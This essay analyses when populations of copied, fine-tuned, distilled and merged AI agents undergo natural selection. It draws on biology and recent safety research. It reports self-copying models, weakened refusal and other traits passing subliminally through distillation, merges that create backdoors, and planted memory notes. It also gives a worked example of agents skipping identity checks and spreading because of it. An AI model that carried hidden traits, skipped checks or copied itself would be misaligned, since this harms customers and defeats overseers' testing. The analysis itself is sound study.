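# When Populations of Copied and Fine-Tuned AI Agents Become Units of Selection

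## What a unit of selection is, and how AI agents are copied

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, such as handling a customer's complaint from first message to refund or finding and repairing a fault in software. Companies run thousands of these agents and seldom build one from scratch. They copy an agent that already works, alter the copy, and keep or drop it depending on how well it serves them. This looks much like evolution by natural selection, whose basic conditions require something that multiplies and passes on its distinctive traits, though it need not be alive or have genes. A common name for such a thing is a unit of selection, meaning an entity whose heritable differences from others of its kind cause it to leave more or fewer descendants.

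Suppose a company uses 9,000 AI agents for customer service, all derived from one language model. Engineers trained the model further in three different ways to produce variants A, B and C, and the company runs 3,000 copies of each. After a month, C has earned the least, and the company shuts down every copy of it. Is anything evolving here, and if so, what?

### Variation, heredity and fitness

The biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: members of a population differ from one another (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population will change. Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open, so it can be cultural as well as genetic. Selection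 can also occur without competition for scarce food. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

The wording needs correcting because fitness itself need not pass from parent to offspring, as Godfrey-Smith (2007) pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. It is enough for a heritable trait to affect reproduction. If tall individuals have more children than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's success from then on.

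The company's three variants differ, and those differences presumably explain some of the difference in earnings. But no agent has reproduced yet. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case, called culling, in which a disease kills individuals of one type faster than individuals of another, so the proportions change even though nobody has offspring. Godfrey-Smith tentatively judges that culling is part of natural selection but not sufficient for it. If the company now fills the 3,000 empty places with new copies of A and B, whether that copying counts as reproduction depends on what an agent is and where its copies come from.

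Selection can still occur when managers do the choosing. Godfrey-Smith considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant within biology. He also allows that selection can act on deliberately steered variation, although selection then explains less of the result.

The speed of copying matters too, and a simple count of offspring misses it. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Each individual leaves exactly two offspring, yet A takes over. To find the factor λ by which a type multiplies per day, one solves

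1 = Σ λ^(−x) · l(x) · m(x),

where the sum runs over ages x, l(x) is the chance of reaching age x and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. For A this gives 1 = 2/λ, so λ = 2. For B it gives 1 = 2/λ², so λ is the square root of 2, about 1.41. After ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. By the same arithmetic, a developer that issues two successors to each version of its agent every month will swamp a rival that issues two every second month, even though no version of either leaves more successors than any other.

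### What an agent consists of, and how people copy it

An AI agent is built around a model, which consists mainly of weights. These are billions, sometimes trillions, of numbers set during training that determine what text the model produces for a given input. The weights are stored in files that anyone with access can copy exactly. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as transcripts of good customer service. It produces either a new set of weights or a small additional file that adjusts the original ones.

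Ordinary code surrounds the model. It places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before whatever the customer writes. It gives the model tools, which are functions the model can call by name, such as a database search or a payment. It also runs the loop in which the model proposes a step, the code carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier work that the code retrieves when they seem relevant. Changing any of these parts can change what the agent does, so two variants with identical weights may still differ in their instructions, memory or code.

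The simplest way to copy an agent is to launch another instance of it, which may not require copying the weights. Servers commonly load the weights once and use them for many conversations at the same time, so a thousand agents may share one copy. Fine-tuning copies the weights and then alters them. In distillation, engineers train a second model, often a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of the first. The second model need not inherit any weights, and it learns only as much of the first one's behaviour as the training examples show. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest version by averaging them number by number. This generally works only if the models share a design and a common ancestor. People can also copy only text, by taking a prompt or template that works well in one agent and using it in another, perhaps one that runs on a different company's model.

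These unusual kinds of parenthood matter because any claim about heritability or fitness assumes that we know who is whose parent, as Godfrey-Smith (2009) observes in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Biology has similar hard cases, such as the quaking aspen groves mentioned in O'Connor's (2012) review of the book, *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Every "tree" in such a grove grows from one shared root system, and the whole grove is arguably a single individual. There is much the same uncertainty about whether a thousand conversations running on one loaded set of weights are a thousand individuals or one.

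*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), an exchange of reviews and replies about the same book, offers a closer parallel to distillation. It discusses an imaginary couple who sequence their genomes and have a computer shuffle the two sequences as sexual reproduction would. A laboratory then builds DNA to the resulting specification, and the couple have a child from it. Daniel Dennett thinks the child is plainly theirs. Godfrey-Smith agrees because a causal process re-creates the parents' structure in a new generation, even though no molecule passes from them to the child. If that is right, a distilled model is a descendant of the model it imitates.

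A merged model has two or more parents. A copied prompt is harder to place in a family tree, since it passes between agents that may be otherwise unrelated. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, call this horizontal transmission and note that bacteria do it with genes and companies do it with each other's ideas. In their view, the more of it there is, the weaker natural selection becomes. A lineage of agents is still a line of variants linked by copying, fine-tuning, merging or distillation, but horizontal transmission connects its branches, so it may look more like a network than a tree.

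### Training is a different process

Training ordinarily involves one model, so there is no population and nothing reproduces. An algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with a target, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Training still resembles selection in that it keeps what works and discards what does not, and people sometimes describe it as evolution.

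*Population Thinking and the Uniqueness of Biological Entities* distinguishes transformational from variational change. In transformational change, a population changes because every member gradually changes in the same way. In variational change, the proportions of different kinds shift, even if each member stays the same. If the company retrains A, B and C on the same new manual and all three become more polite, the average agent has changed without any selection among agents. If the company drops the rudest variant and copies the others, the change is variational.

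Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, mathematically separates prediction by a single model from competition between lineages of models. For a single model with fixed weights that predicts the next fragment of text, Dalla Riva proves that the lowest reachable prediction error is the sum of an unavoidable part and an excess. The excess is zero exactly when the model distinguishes all the situations that its training text distinguishes. This theorem does not involve heredity, so Dalla Riva has to add explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection to draw conclusions about competition between lineages. The experiments use very small models trained on translations of books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, so they test the theory but do not describe commercial systems.

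The line between training and selection can blur, because some training methods generate many candidate models and build new ones from the best, which is selection inside the laboratory. The question about agents as units of selection arises later, among finished variants that somebody could deploy. Training produces the differences between these variants, and customers, managers and competition from rival products help determine which ones have successors.

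### Replicators and interactors

Biologists argued for years about the unit of selection, partly because they meant different things by it. Richard Dawkins argued in the 1970s that only genes qualify, because organisms die while genes last through their copies. Critics such as Stephen Jay Gould replied that natural selection acts on whole organisms, never on a gene alone. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, credits the philosopher David Hull with clearing up much of this confusion by separating two roles. A replicator passes on its structure largely intact through successive rounds of copying. An interactor interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, and its success or failure determines which replicators multiply. Dawkins's term for roughly this second role was "vehicle". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) opens with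 a herd of deer in which the swifter deer escape predators and leave more fawns. The deer are the interactors, and the genes that help make them swift are the replicators.

In the customer-service company, the replicators are the stored packages of weights, instructions and code. The interactors are the running agents, because customers deal with them, or perhaps whole teams of agents if the company judges and replaces them as teams. The packages count as replicators even though they cannot copy themselves. Genes also need a great deal of cellular machinery to be copied, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) compares the situation to photocopying, where the machine does all the work but we are interested in the page.

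Dawkins also distinguished germ-line replicators, such as the DNA in a chicken's egg, from dead-end replicators, such as the DNA in its wing. Only the germ-line kind is a possible ancestor of an endless line of copies. Most running agents are like the DNA in the wing. A server starts one from the stored package, and the agent deals with its customers and shuts down without leaving anything behind. So if the company replaces the 3,000 copies of C with 1,500 more of A and 1,500 more of B, that is closer to a body growing new cells than to a population breeding. A reproduces in the sense that matters for evolution when engineers use its package as the starting point for new variants. A variant's fitness is therefore the expected number of copies or descendants it leaves that can themselves be copied again, and a count of running instances can mislead. Memory is an exception, because a running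 agent becomes an ancestor if the company installs the notes it has built up in its successors.

Hull's definition of a replicator is stricter than selection requires. Godfrey-Smith's 2007 paper argues that copying need not meet any fixed standard of fidelity, as long as parents and offspring are more alike than individuals picked at random from different generations. This makes it easier to apply selection to merging and distillation, in which no structure need survive intact. Like a child, a merged model may be a poor copy of each parent and still belong to a population that evolves.

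### Paradigm, minimal and marginal populations

The looser the requirements for evolving by natural selection, the more things meet them, and the less we learn from knowing that something does. This problem motivates Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book. Its basic notion is the Darwinian population, a "collection of particular things" with the capacity to evolve by natural selection, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. These populations come in three grades: paradigm cases can produce new and useful structures, such as eyes; minimal cases meet the bare conditions; and marginal cases only approximate them. Boudry and Friederich consider most computer viruses marginal, since they multiply at different rates but have no source of new variation.

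Godfrey-Smith sorts populations by an admittedly incomplete list of properties that come in degrees, of which five apply readily to the company's agents.

Fidelity of heredity is how closely offspring resemble their parents. Dennett explains in the 2011 exchange that when fidelity is very low, copying errors destroy adaptations faster than they can accumulate. Copying a file has close to the highest possible fidelity. Fine-tuning and distillation have lower fidelity, and how much of an agent's behaviour survives them has to be measured by experiment.

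At first, the company lacks abundant variation. With three variants and exact copying, selection can run for at most two rounds. C is eliminated first, then A or B, which leaves only one variant. Selection can continue only if engineers keep making new variants from the survivors.

Competition, in Godfrey-Smith's sense, is the degree to which one member's reproduction comes at the expense of another's. A fixed budget for 9,000 agents makes competition strong if the places an agent fills also help determine whether engineers build on it. Lewontin's example of bacteria shows that selection can occur without competition. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations (2022)* defends Godfrey-Smith's claim that competition is a core attribute of the paradigm cases, which is compatible with Lewontin's position because he was stating the minimum conditions for selection.

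Continuity means that small changes in an individual have small effects on its fitness. Without it there is no gradual path to a better design, and populations get stuck on poor ones. Continuity probably varies a lot in agents. An engineer could rephrase most of a system prompt with no effect on earnings, then halve them by altering one line about who qualifies for a refund. O'Connor argues that such variation is a problem for the scheme, because a population whose fitness landscape is half flat and half jagged can have the same average continuity as one whose landscape is moderately smooth throughout, although the two will evolve differently. Godfrey-Smith replies that the scheme is an aid to thinking, and that "high" and "low" may be as precise as it can get. That seems fair, but it means nobody should expect to calculate how Darwinian a fleet of agents is.

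It also matters how much success depends on intrinsic character. Selection is involved when a deer dies because it is slow, but not when it is killed by lightning. If the company's software routed the angriest customers to C, then C's poor earnings reflect the customers, and dropping it is a matter of luck, which biologists call drift. Assigning customers to variants at random would largely fix this. The biologist David Queller, writing in the exchange with Dennett and colleagues, describes a subtler version of the problem, in which a good gene of small effect can disappear because it sits beside a bad one. An excellent set of instructions can vanish in the same way if the only variant that carries it has poor weights.

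Boudry and Friederich use this framework against an argument by the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who reasoned in 2023 that AI systems will satisfy Lewontin's conditions and that selection will therefore tend to make them selfish. They accept that the conditions hold in the minimal sense but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that when engineers foresee the effects of their changes, redesign products in large leaps and choose the traits they want, the process is far from the paradigm cases on which our expectations about evolved creatures rest. They are surely right on the logical point, since the three conditions imply that a population will change but not in which direction.

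Lewontin describes an experiment in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA molecules in a test tube with an enzyme that copies them, and copying errors produced mutants. In the presence of a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis, one resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. Over 41 minutes, that is a thousandfold increase for the original and an increase of nearly one and a half million times for the mutant. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, and resistance brought no advantage. The molecules and the way they copied were the same in both cases, so the mutant's advantage depended on the chemical the experimenters added. Similarly, the way the company measures profit affects which variants it keeps. If it counts only this month's sales, a variant that talks customers into things they do not need may rank highest. If it subtracts refunds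 and lost customers over the following year, it may shut that variant down.

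## What copies of an agent inherit and how they come to differ

Changing how the company measures profit changes which of its variants survive, but it does not create new ones. For selection to continue past a round or two, successors must resemble the agents they came from but still differ from them. How similar they are depends on how people make the copies.

| Way of copying | What passes on | How faithfully | Where differences come from | Cost |
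|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the weights | All the weights | Perfectly | Nowhere | Copying a file |
| Fine-tuned copy | The parent's weights, slightly altered | Closely, unless the new examples contradict a tendency | The choice of examples and training method | One short training run |
| Distilled student | Behaviour that the teacher's outputs show, and sometimes behaviour they do not show | Partly | The choice of outputs, and imperfect learning | Generating the outputs, then training on them |
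| Merged model | A blend of the parents' weights | Partly, from each parent | The choice of parents and proportions | Arithmetic on files |
| Copied prompt | Text | Word for word, though another model may respond to it differently | Editing | Almost nothing |
| Copied memory | Notes from earlier work | Word for word, or loosely if software summarises them | The agent's own experience | Almost nothing |

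### Why exact copying stops evolution

If the company copies A's weights a thousand times, the last copy is identical to the first. The copies will still behave somewhat differently, because they serve different customers and because their words are usually generated partly at random. But those differences aren't written into the stored weights, so later copies don't inherit them, and once selection has left only A, exact copying can't produce new differences that later copies could inherit.

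The same holds for an agent that copies itself. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, notes that Pan and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that an agent can copy the file containing its own weights. Hintze argues that this is replication without evolution, since a perfect copy offers selection nothing to choose between. (This also makes exact copying a possible safeguard.)

Selection can push a lineage towards exact copying. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a lineage that mutates less tends to leave more working descendants. In living things, chance and the extra time and energy needed for accurate copying keep the mutation rate above zero. Software has no such minimum rate, so a lineage of programs could evolve perfect copying and then stop evolving.

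### Evolution in very small models

Hintze tested these ideas on language models with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, small enough to train from scratch in every generation. Each model had learned to produce a text that Hintze calls its genome. This text was both the program for training a new model and that model's training data. A language model picks each character according to probabilities, so it sometimes picks a wrong one, and these errors were the mutations. The experiment ran in an isolated environment that supplied the computing but did not determine what any offspring would be.

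Over three generations of the first lineage, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. All the others failed, because a random error in a program nearly always breaks it. Hintze then added text that the program ignored, where mutations did no damage and were inherited. In one model, an error in this text turned "ever" into "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring had the same error. One of those offspring then passed the error on to all 20 of its own.

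For the main experiment Hintze built a deliberately poor copier, only about 5.5% of whose offspring were exact copies, and started a population of 100. Every model had the same computing budget B. Its own training used up an amount C, and each offspring cost R, so it could produce

k = (B − C) / R

offspring, rounded down. With B at 40 trillion operations, C at 15.6 trillion and R at 1 trillion, the ancestor had 24. Hintze pooled everyone's offspring and drew the next 100 models from them at random. A model could therefore gain ground by copying itself more accurately or by training more cheaply.

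The population nearly died out in generations 1 to 3, when each had only 7 to 12 working models. But after 16 generations the share of exact copies had risen to 92%. Two mutations account for the rise, and all 88 working models in the last generation carried both. Each had disabled two lines of settings. The first made the model slightly larger, and the second made it learn in bigger steps.

In an earlier experiment, Hintze chose parents only by how few resources they used to copy themselves. One mutant had destroyed its own settings and barely trained its offspring, so it used very few. It took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, and a count of copies alone would have ranked it the fittest. But its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

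Hintze also followed single lineages to see what happens to traits that are not under selection. One carried a short story by Ambrose Bierce that had no function. Selection for accurate and efficient copying cut the resources needed per copy more than 20,000-fold, while the story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Another lineage carried 100 quiz facts, of which 26 had mutated after 300 steps. Hintze selected a third lineage only on its score in a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. It played perfectly by step 107, but a mutation along the way had doubled the resources needed for copying, which did not affect the score.

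In the next experiment, which was closer to ordinary copying, each model produced a program that copied the parent's weights directly and changed a few at random. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations, on the same game. Average scores among working models rose from 50% to between 57% and 60% and then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection removed them. In twelve other populations, a change that disabled the mutating step arose independently, and from then on the models copied themselves perfectly. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero to prevent this, all 80 further populations died out.

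None of these experiments tested the method companies commonly use, which is to copy the weights and fine-tune the copy, though Hintze suggests it as a possible way out of the freezing problem. There are two reasons to expect different results from fine-tuning. First, random changes to weights mostly break things, whereas engineers choose training examples with an effect in mind, so most of their variants presumably work. Second, the frozen populations controlled their own mutation rate, but the company's engineers will keep making new versions of A even if exact copying would serve A better. So the freezing is no reason to think that evolution among commercial agents would stop by itself.

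### What survives fine-tuning

A fine-tuned copy starts with all of its parent's weights, and making one takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor, to train each 6.9-billion-weight model from scratch. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model of similar size dozens of times on one rented processor. This difference in computing helps explain why public sites such as Hugging Face host large family trees of fine-tuned models.

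Whether a tendency survives further training depends on what the new examples contain. Tice and colleagues added made-up documents about AI systems behaving well to one model's original training text, where they formed about 1% of the total. In test scenarios, that model chose the harmful option 9% of the time, against 45% for an ordinary model. Both models then went through the same further training for safety and helpfulness. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, they chose the harmful option 9% and 34% of the time, so much of the early difference had survived. Bad tendencies did not persist in the same way. A model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI was slightly worse than the ordinary one before the further training and better afterwards.

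*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained Claude models on documents about the values it wants Claude to have and on stories about admirable AI systems. The models behaved better, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a tendency that was much easier to remove. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about a charter of rules for dispatching trading ships, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In another run, they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit,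 and the model followed the charter 13% of the time. It still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so questioning it would not have revealed the change.

These results are compatible if tendencies usually survive unrelated training but a small amount of contradictory training can change them. Suppose the company fine-tunes A on transcripts from its best salespeople. If the salespeople are honest in the transcripts, A's successor will probably be about as honest as A. But if one transcript in fifty shows a salesperson misstating the refund policy to save a sale, the successor may be less honest.

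Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the training examples don't cover. *HyperSafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless data raised the rate of harmful responses from under 5% to over 40%. But *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared several low-compute fine-tuning methods and found that they could preserve, reduce or improve safety, depending on the method and model. In *Objective Matters* (2026), most shifts in undesirable personality traits after harmless fine-tuning were too small to distinguish from chance, and two training methods produced almost no shift.

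A more dramatic side effect is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training earlier usually avoided it. The misalignment also seems reversible. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a second round of fine-tuning on good examples left little of it in most cases. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports models that switched back and forth between misaligned and aligned as the training data changed.

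In a related effect that biologists call pleiotropy, one gene influences several traits, so selecting for one trait also changes the others. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) deliberately produced a similar effect in models. A first round of training tied two behaviours together without making the model show either. Later fine-tuning on one behaviour brought out both, while models that had skipped the first round showed only the one they were trained on. If an agent's persuasiveness were tied to dishonesty in this way, a company that selected for persuasiveness would also get dishonesty.

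### Distillation and hidden traits

Distillation loses some of what the teacher knows, and Hintze measured how much with Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial model with 0.6 billion weights. A student model that started with random weights learned from text the original had generated, and also learned to reproduce a genome like those in the earlier experiments. After about one billion tokens, most of its copies of the genome worked, but knowledge passed on much less well. After two billion tokens, which took about two days on a powerful rented processor, the student had gained only a third of its teacher's advantage over random guessing on standard tests.

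More text would have helped, but Hintze could not tell how much, because the results fit both a curve that levels off at about 41% of the teacher's advantage and a straight line that keeps rising. Hintze estimates that teaching 100 students with ten billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Companies can avoid much of the loss between teacher and student by starting with a student that has already learned the language and many of the facts.

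Some traits pass through distillation even when the training examples seem unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this student model now sometimes says the cat, although its fine-tuning examples contained neither the instruction nor any mention of cats.

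Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. While a model processes text it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. If h(x) stands for the activations on a prompt x, the effect of the instruction on the teacher is roughly a constant shift,

v = average of [h(x with the instruction) − h(x without it)].

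This shift makes the model more likely to talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks. When the student learns to imitate those numbers, it learns a similar shift, and so it also learns to like cats. Students barely picked up the trait when the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing its numbers, but they did pick it up when the researchers replaced the instruction with the shift alone. The explanation also predicts which traits will not pass to students. Adding the corresponding shift did not make the model favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn to like those animals either.

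It would also explain why teacher and student usually have to come from the same original model, since a shift that means "cats" in one model may mean nothing in another. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. Rewording the examples may not stop the transfer, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which traits survived faithful paraphrasing. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined 30 traits and found clusters of related ones that passed together, although the strength of any one trait's transmission varied greatly.

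Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. They found it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing by training only a small set of added weights, but it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. In the best case, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the standard prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for an untreated model. Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only with LoRA-style training, but they regard this as part of how it works rather than a reason to dismiss it. Either way, LoRA is common enough that the effect could matter in practice. Cloud and colleagues also found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose fine-tuning methods OpenAI has not published.

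Owls and wolves are harmless, but König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, studied a trait that matters for safety. They weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests, then trained students only on its answers to innocent questions. Their measure of transmission is

τ = (s₁ − s₀) / (t₁ − t₀),

where t₁ and t₀ are the rates at which the weakened and the normal teacher complied with harmful requests, and s₁ and s₀ are the rates for their students. In a Qwen model these were 92%, 4%, 60% and 6%, so τ was 54/88, or 0.61. This is close to what biologists mean by heritability, the share of a difference between parents that reappears in their offspring. But it was not a constant. In a Llama model a teacher that complied 45% of the time had a student that complied only 5% of the time, and τ reached 0.25 to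 0.32 only when the teacher complied with nearly everything.

Evolution needs traits to last for more than one generation, and Vo and colleagues tracked one over ten generations. They trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the owl-preferring model generated. Each new model then generated the numbers used to train the next fresh copy, in three separate lineages. When asked to choose an animal, the first model always named the owl. Its students named it in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the original model never named it in 300 attempts. The researchers had picked two of the three lineages because their teachers produced plenty of usable data, so a typical lineage might lose the trait sooner.

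When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt, none of the tenth-generation models named an owl in 180 answers, but their activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every prompt. Adding one such model's shift to the untreated model made it name owls in 18.9% of its answers, also without the system prompt. The tenth-generation models had the trait without showing it, much as a person can carry a recessive gene. A company that tested its agents only without the system prompt would miss the trait and keep copying them. Nobody has tested whether a model that never shows the trait can pass it on.

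Roe, Sanderson and colleagues asked in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) whether traits grow stronger when models learn from text that openly displays them. They studied seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. When every generation started from the original model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. Only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents showed clear growth, usually along with a loss of coherence. In one case, using 26 starting examples instead of 24 turned growth into decline.

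Traits often grew when each generation continued from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. Some traits nearly reached their maximum. The growth mostly stopped when Roe and colleagues restarted each generation from the original weights. Companies that build each new version of an agent on the last one, guided by customers' preferences, are closer to the first arrangement.

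### Merged models

The simplest merger computes each new weight as

w = λ·w₁ + (1 − λ)·w₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the parents' weights and λ is the first parent's share. It needs no training. Nineteenth-century critics of Darwin thought heredity worked like this in animals, and saw that it would be a problem for the theory. If every child is the average of two unrelated parents, the variance in the population halves in each generation and selection soon has little left to work on. Genes solved the problem because they pass on whole. Averaged weights do not, so a company that merged all its variants with one another would soon have a very uniform fleet.

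When models are merged, their behaviour may not blend as smoothly as their weights. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged safety-trained models with the raw models they came from, in varying proportions. As the raw model's share grew, scores for avoiding toxic language fell towards the raw model's level, but scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, presumably because both parents had much the same knowledge.

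Merging can also produce traits that neither parent had, so testing both parents is not enough to show that the merged model is safe. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that harmless components may combine into a model with unexpected weaknesses. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026) cites studies in which merging weakened backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) and others in which backdoors appeared only after the merger.

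### Prompts and memories

An exact copy of a prompt can produce different behaviour when it is given to a different model. An instruction to "do whatever it takes to keep the customer" might lead one model to offer a discount and another to invent a deadline.

Memory differs from the other channels because its variation comes from the agent's own experience. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) calls agents "Lamarckian machines", after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. Although a blacksmith's children do not inherit their parent's muscles, an agent started from another agent's files does inherit the notes that agent made. If A discovers that customers accept a refund in vouchers when it mentions cash only at the end, every successor with A's memory can use the trick from its first day.

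*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such memories reach descendants undiluted. A malicious note planted once could then persist for generations, and one customer's private details could reach agents that serve other people. This holds for notes copied word for word, but many systems summarise their notes to save space. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising gradually changes what the notes mean. For example, a customer's mild preference can become stronger or weaker after several rounds.

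Inherited notes can have large effects. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that biased memories made agents use their tools worse with every model tested, sometimes almost as badly when only a small share of the notes was biased. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that some models drifted away from their usual manner during long programming sessions, and that replacing the transcript with a summary did not reliably restore it. If the company replaced A's weights with a safer model's but kept A's notes, some of A's habits could well return.

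## How commercial choice turns into selection

Inheritance can preserve a habit within a lineage, but the habit becomes common only if that lineage leaves more successors than others. In a company, people decide how many successors a variant leaves, usually based on revenue, test scores and how many users come back.

### From sales to successors

High revenue leads to more copies only if somebody uses revenue to choose which variant to run or build on. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company chose which versions of ChatGPT to release. Engineers tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into a candidate model. They scored the candidate on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics and programming, and checked its safety. Expert testers also talked to it. If it still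 looked good, the company ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the candidate while the rest kept the old version, and compared ratings and usage. If the candidate did well, the company released it to everyone.

By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Public benchmark ranks affect selection less directly. A high rank leads businesses to try a model, and the revenue from them pays for servers to run it and gives the developer a reason to base the next version on it.

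A variant can fail at any of these stages. If engineers build only on variants they have released, its fitness over one release cycle is

w = P · Q · S,

where P is the chance that it passes the company's tests, Q is the chance of release once it has passed, and S is the expected number of successors that engineers build from a released variant and that can themselves be copied again. A variant with a P of 50%, a Q of 40% and an S of 5 has a fitness of 1, so its line holds steady on average. One that earns a fortune but that nobody ever builds on has a fitness of 0.

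*Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) distinguishes a developer's engineered objective, such as a reward or a benchmark result, from realised reproductive fitness, which is what a lineage contributes to later generations. The objective influences fitness, but so do the copying rules and the environment.

Several groups of people act as selectors. Developers decide which models to release and which to withdraw. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because monitoring software had flagged more content. Business customers choose which models to use in their own products, and some fine-tune them, but they depend on the developer. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down every version that customers have fine-tuned from it, however profitable.

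Users select models by returning, rating answers and cancelling subscriptions. Platforms, the services through which people reach a model, decide which model users get by default. OpenAI both develops the models behind ChatGPT and runs the platform. When it removed GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, so even users who did nothing increased the newer models' usage.

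### The Price equation

George Price published an equation in 1970 that calculates how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In words, the change in the mean equals the covariance of fitness with the trait, plus the fitness-weighted average change between parent and offspring, each divided by mean fitness. In symbols,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄,

where z is a variant's value for the trait, w is its fitness, Δz is the difference between its successors' value and its own, E means the average over all parents, and a bar marks a mean. The covariance is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) calls the first part the selection term. The second part covers everything that happens during copying, such as fine-tuning.

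Suppose the customer-service company requires its agents to check a customer's identity before paying a refund. It runs equal numbers of three new variants, D, E and F, which skip the check at different rates. Customers like quick refunds, so the variants that skip more checks do better.

| Variant | Tasks on which it skips the check | Copies left per copy | Share of the next cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
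| D | 1% | 0.8 | 26.7% |
| E | 5% | 1.0 | 33.3% |
| F | 10% | 1.2 | 40.0% |

The mean rate of skipping starts at 16/3, or 5.3%, and mean fitness is 1. The covariance is the mean of w times z, minus the product of their means:

(0.8 × 1 + 1.0 × 5 + 1.2 × 10)/3 − 1 × 5.33 = 0.60 percentage points.

With faithful copying, the second term is zero, so the mean rises from 5.3% to 5.9%, though no variant has changed its behaviour and nobody has asked for more skipped checks. After ten such cycles, the mean would be about 9.2%. It could not pass 10%, F's rate, unless somebody made a variant that skipped more checks.

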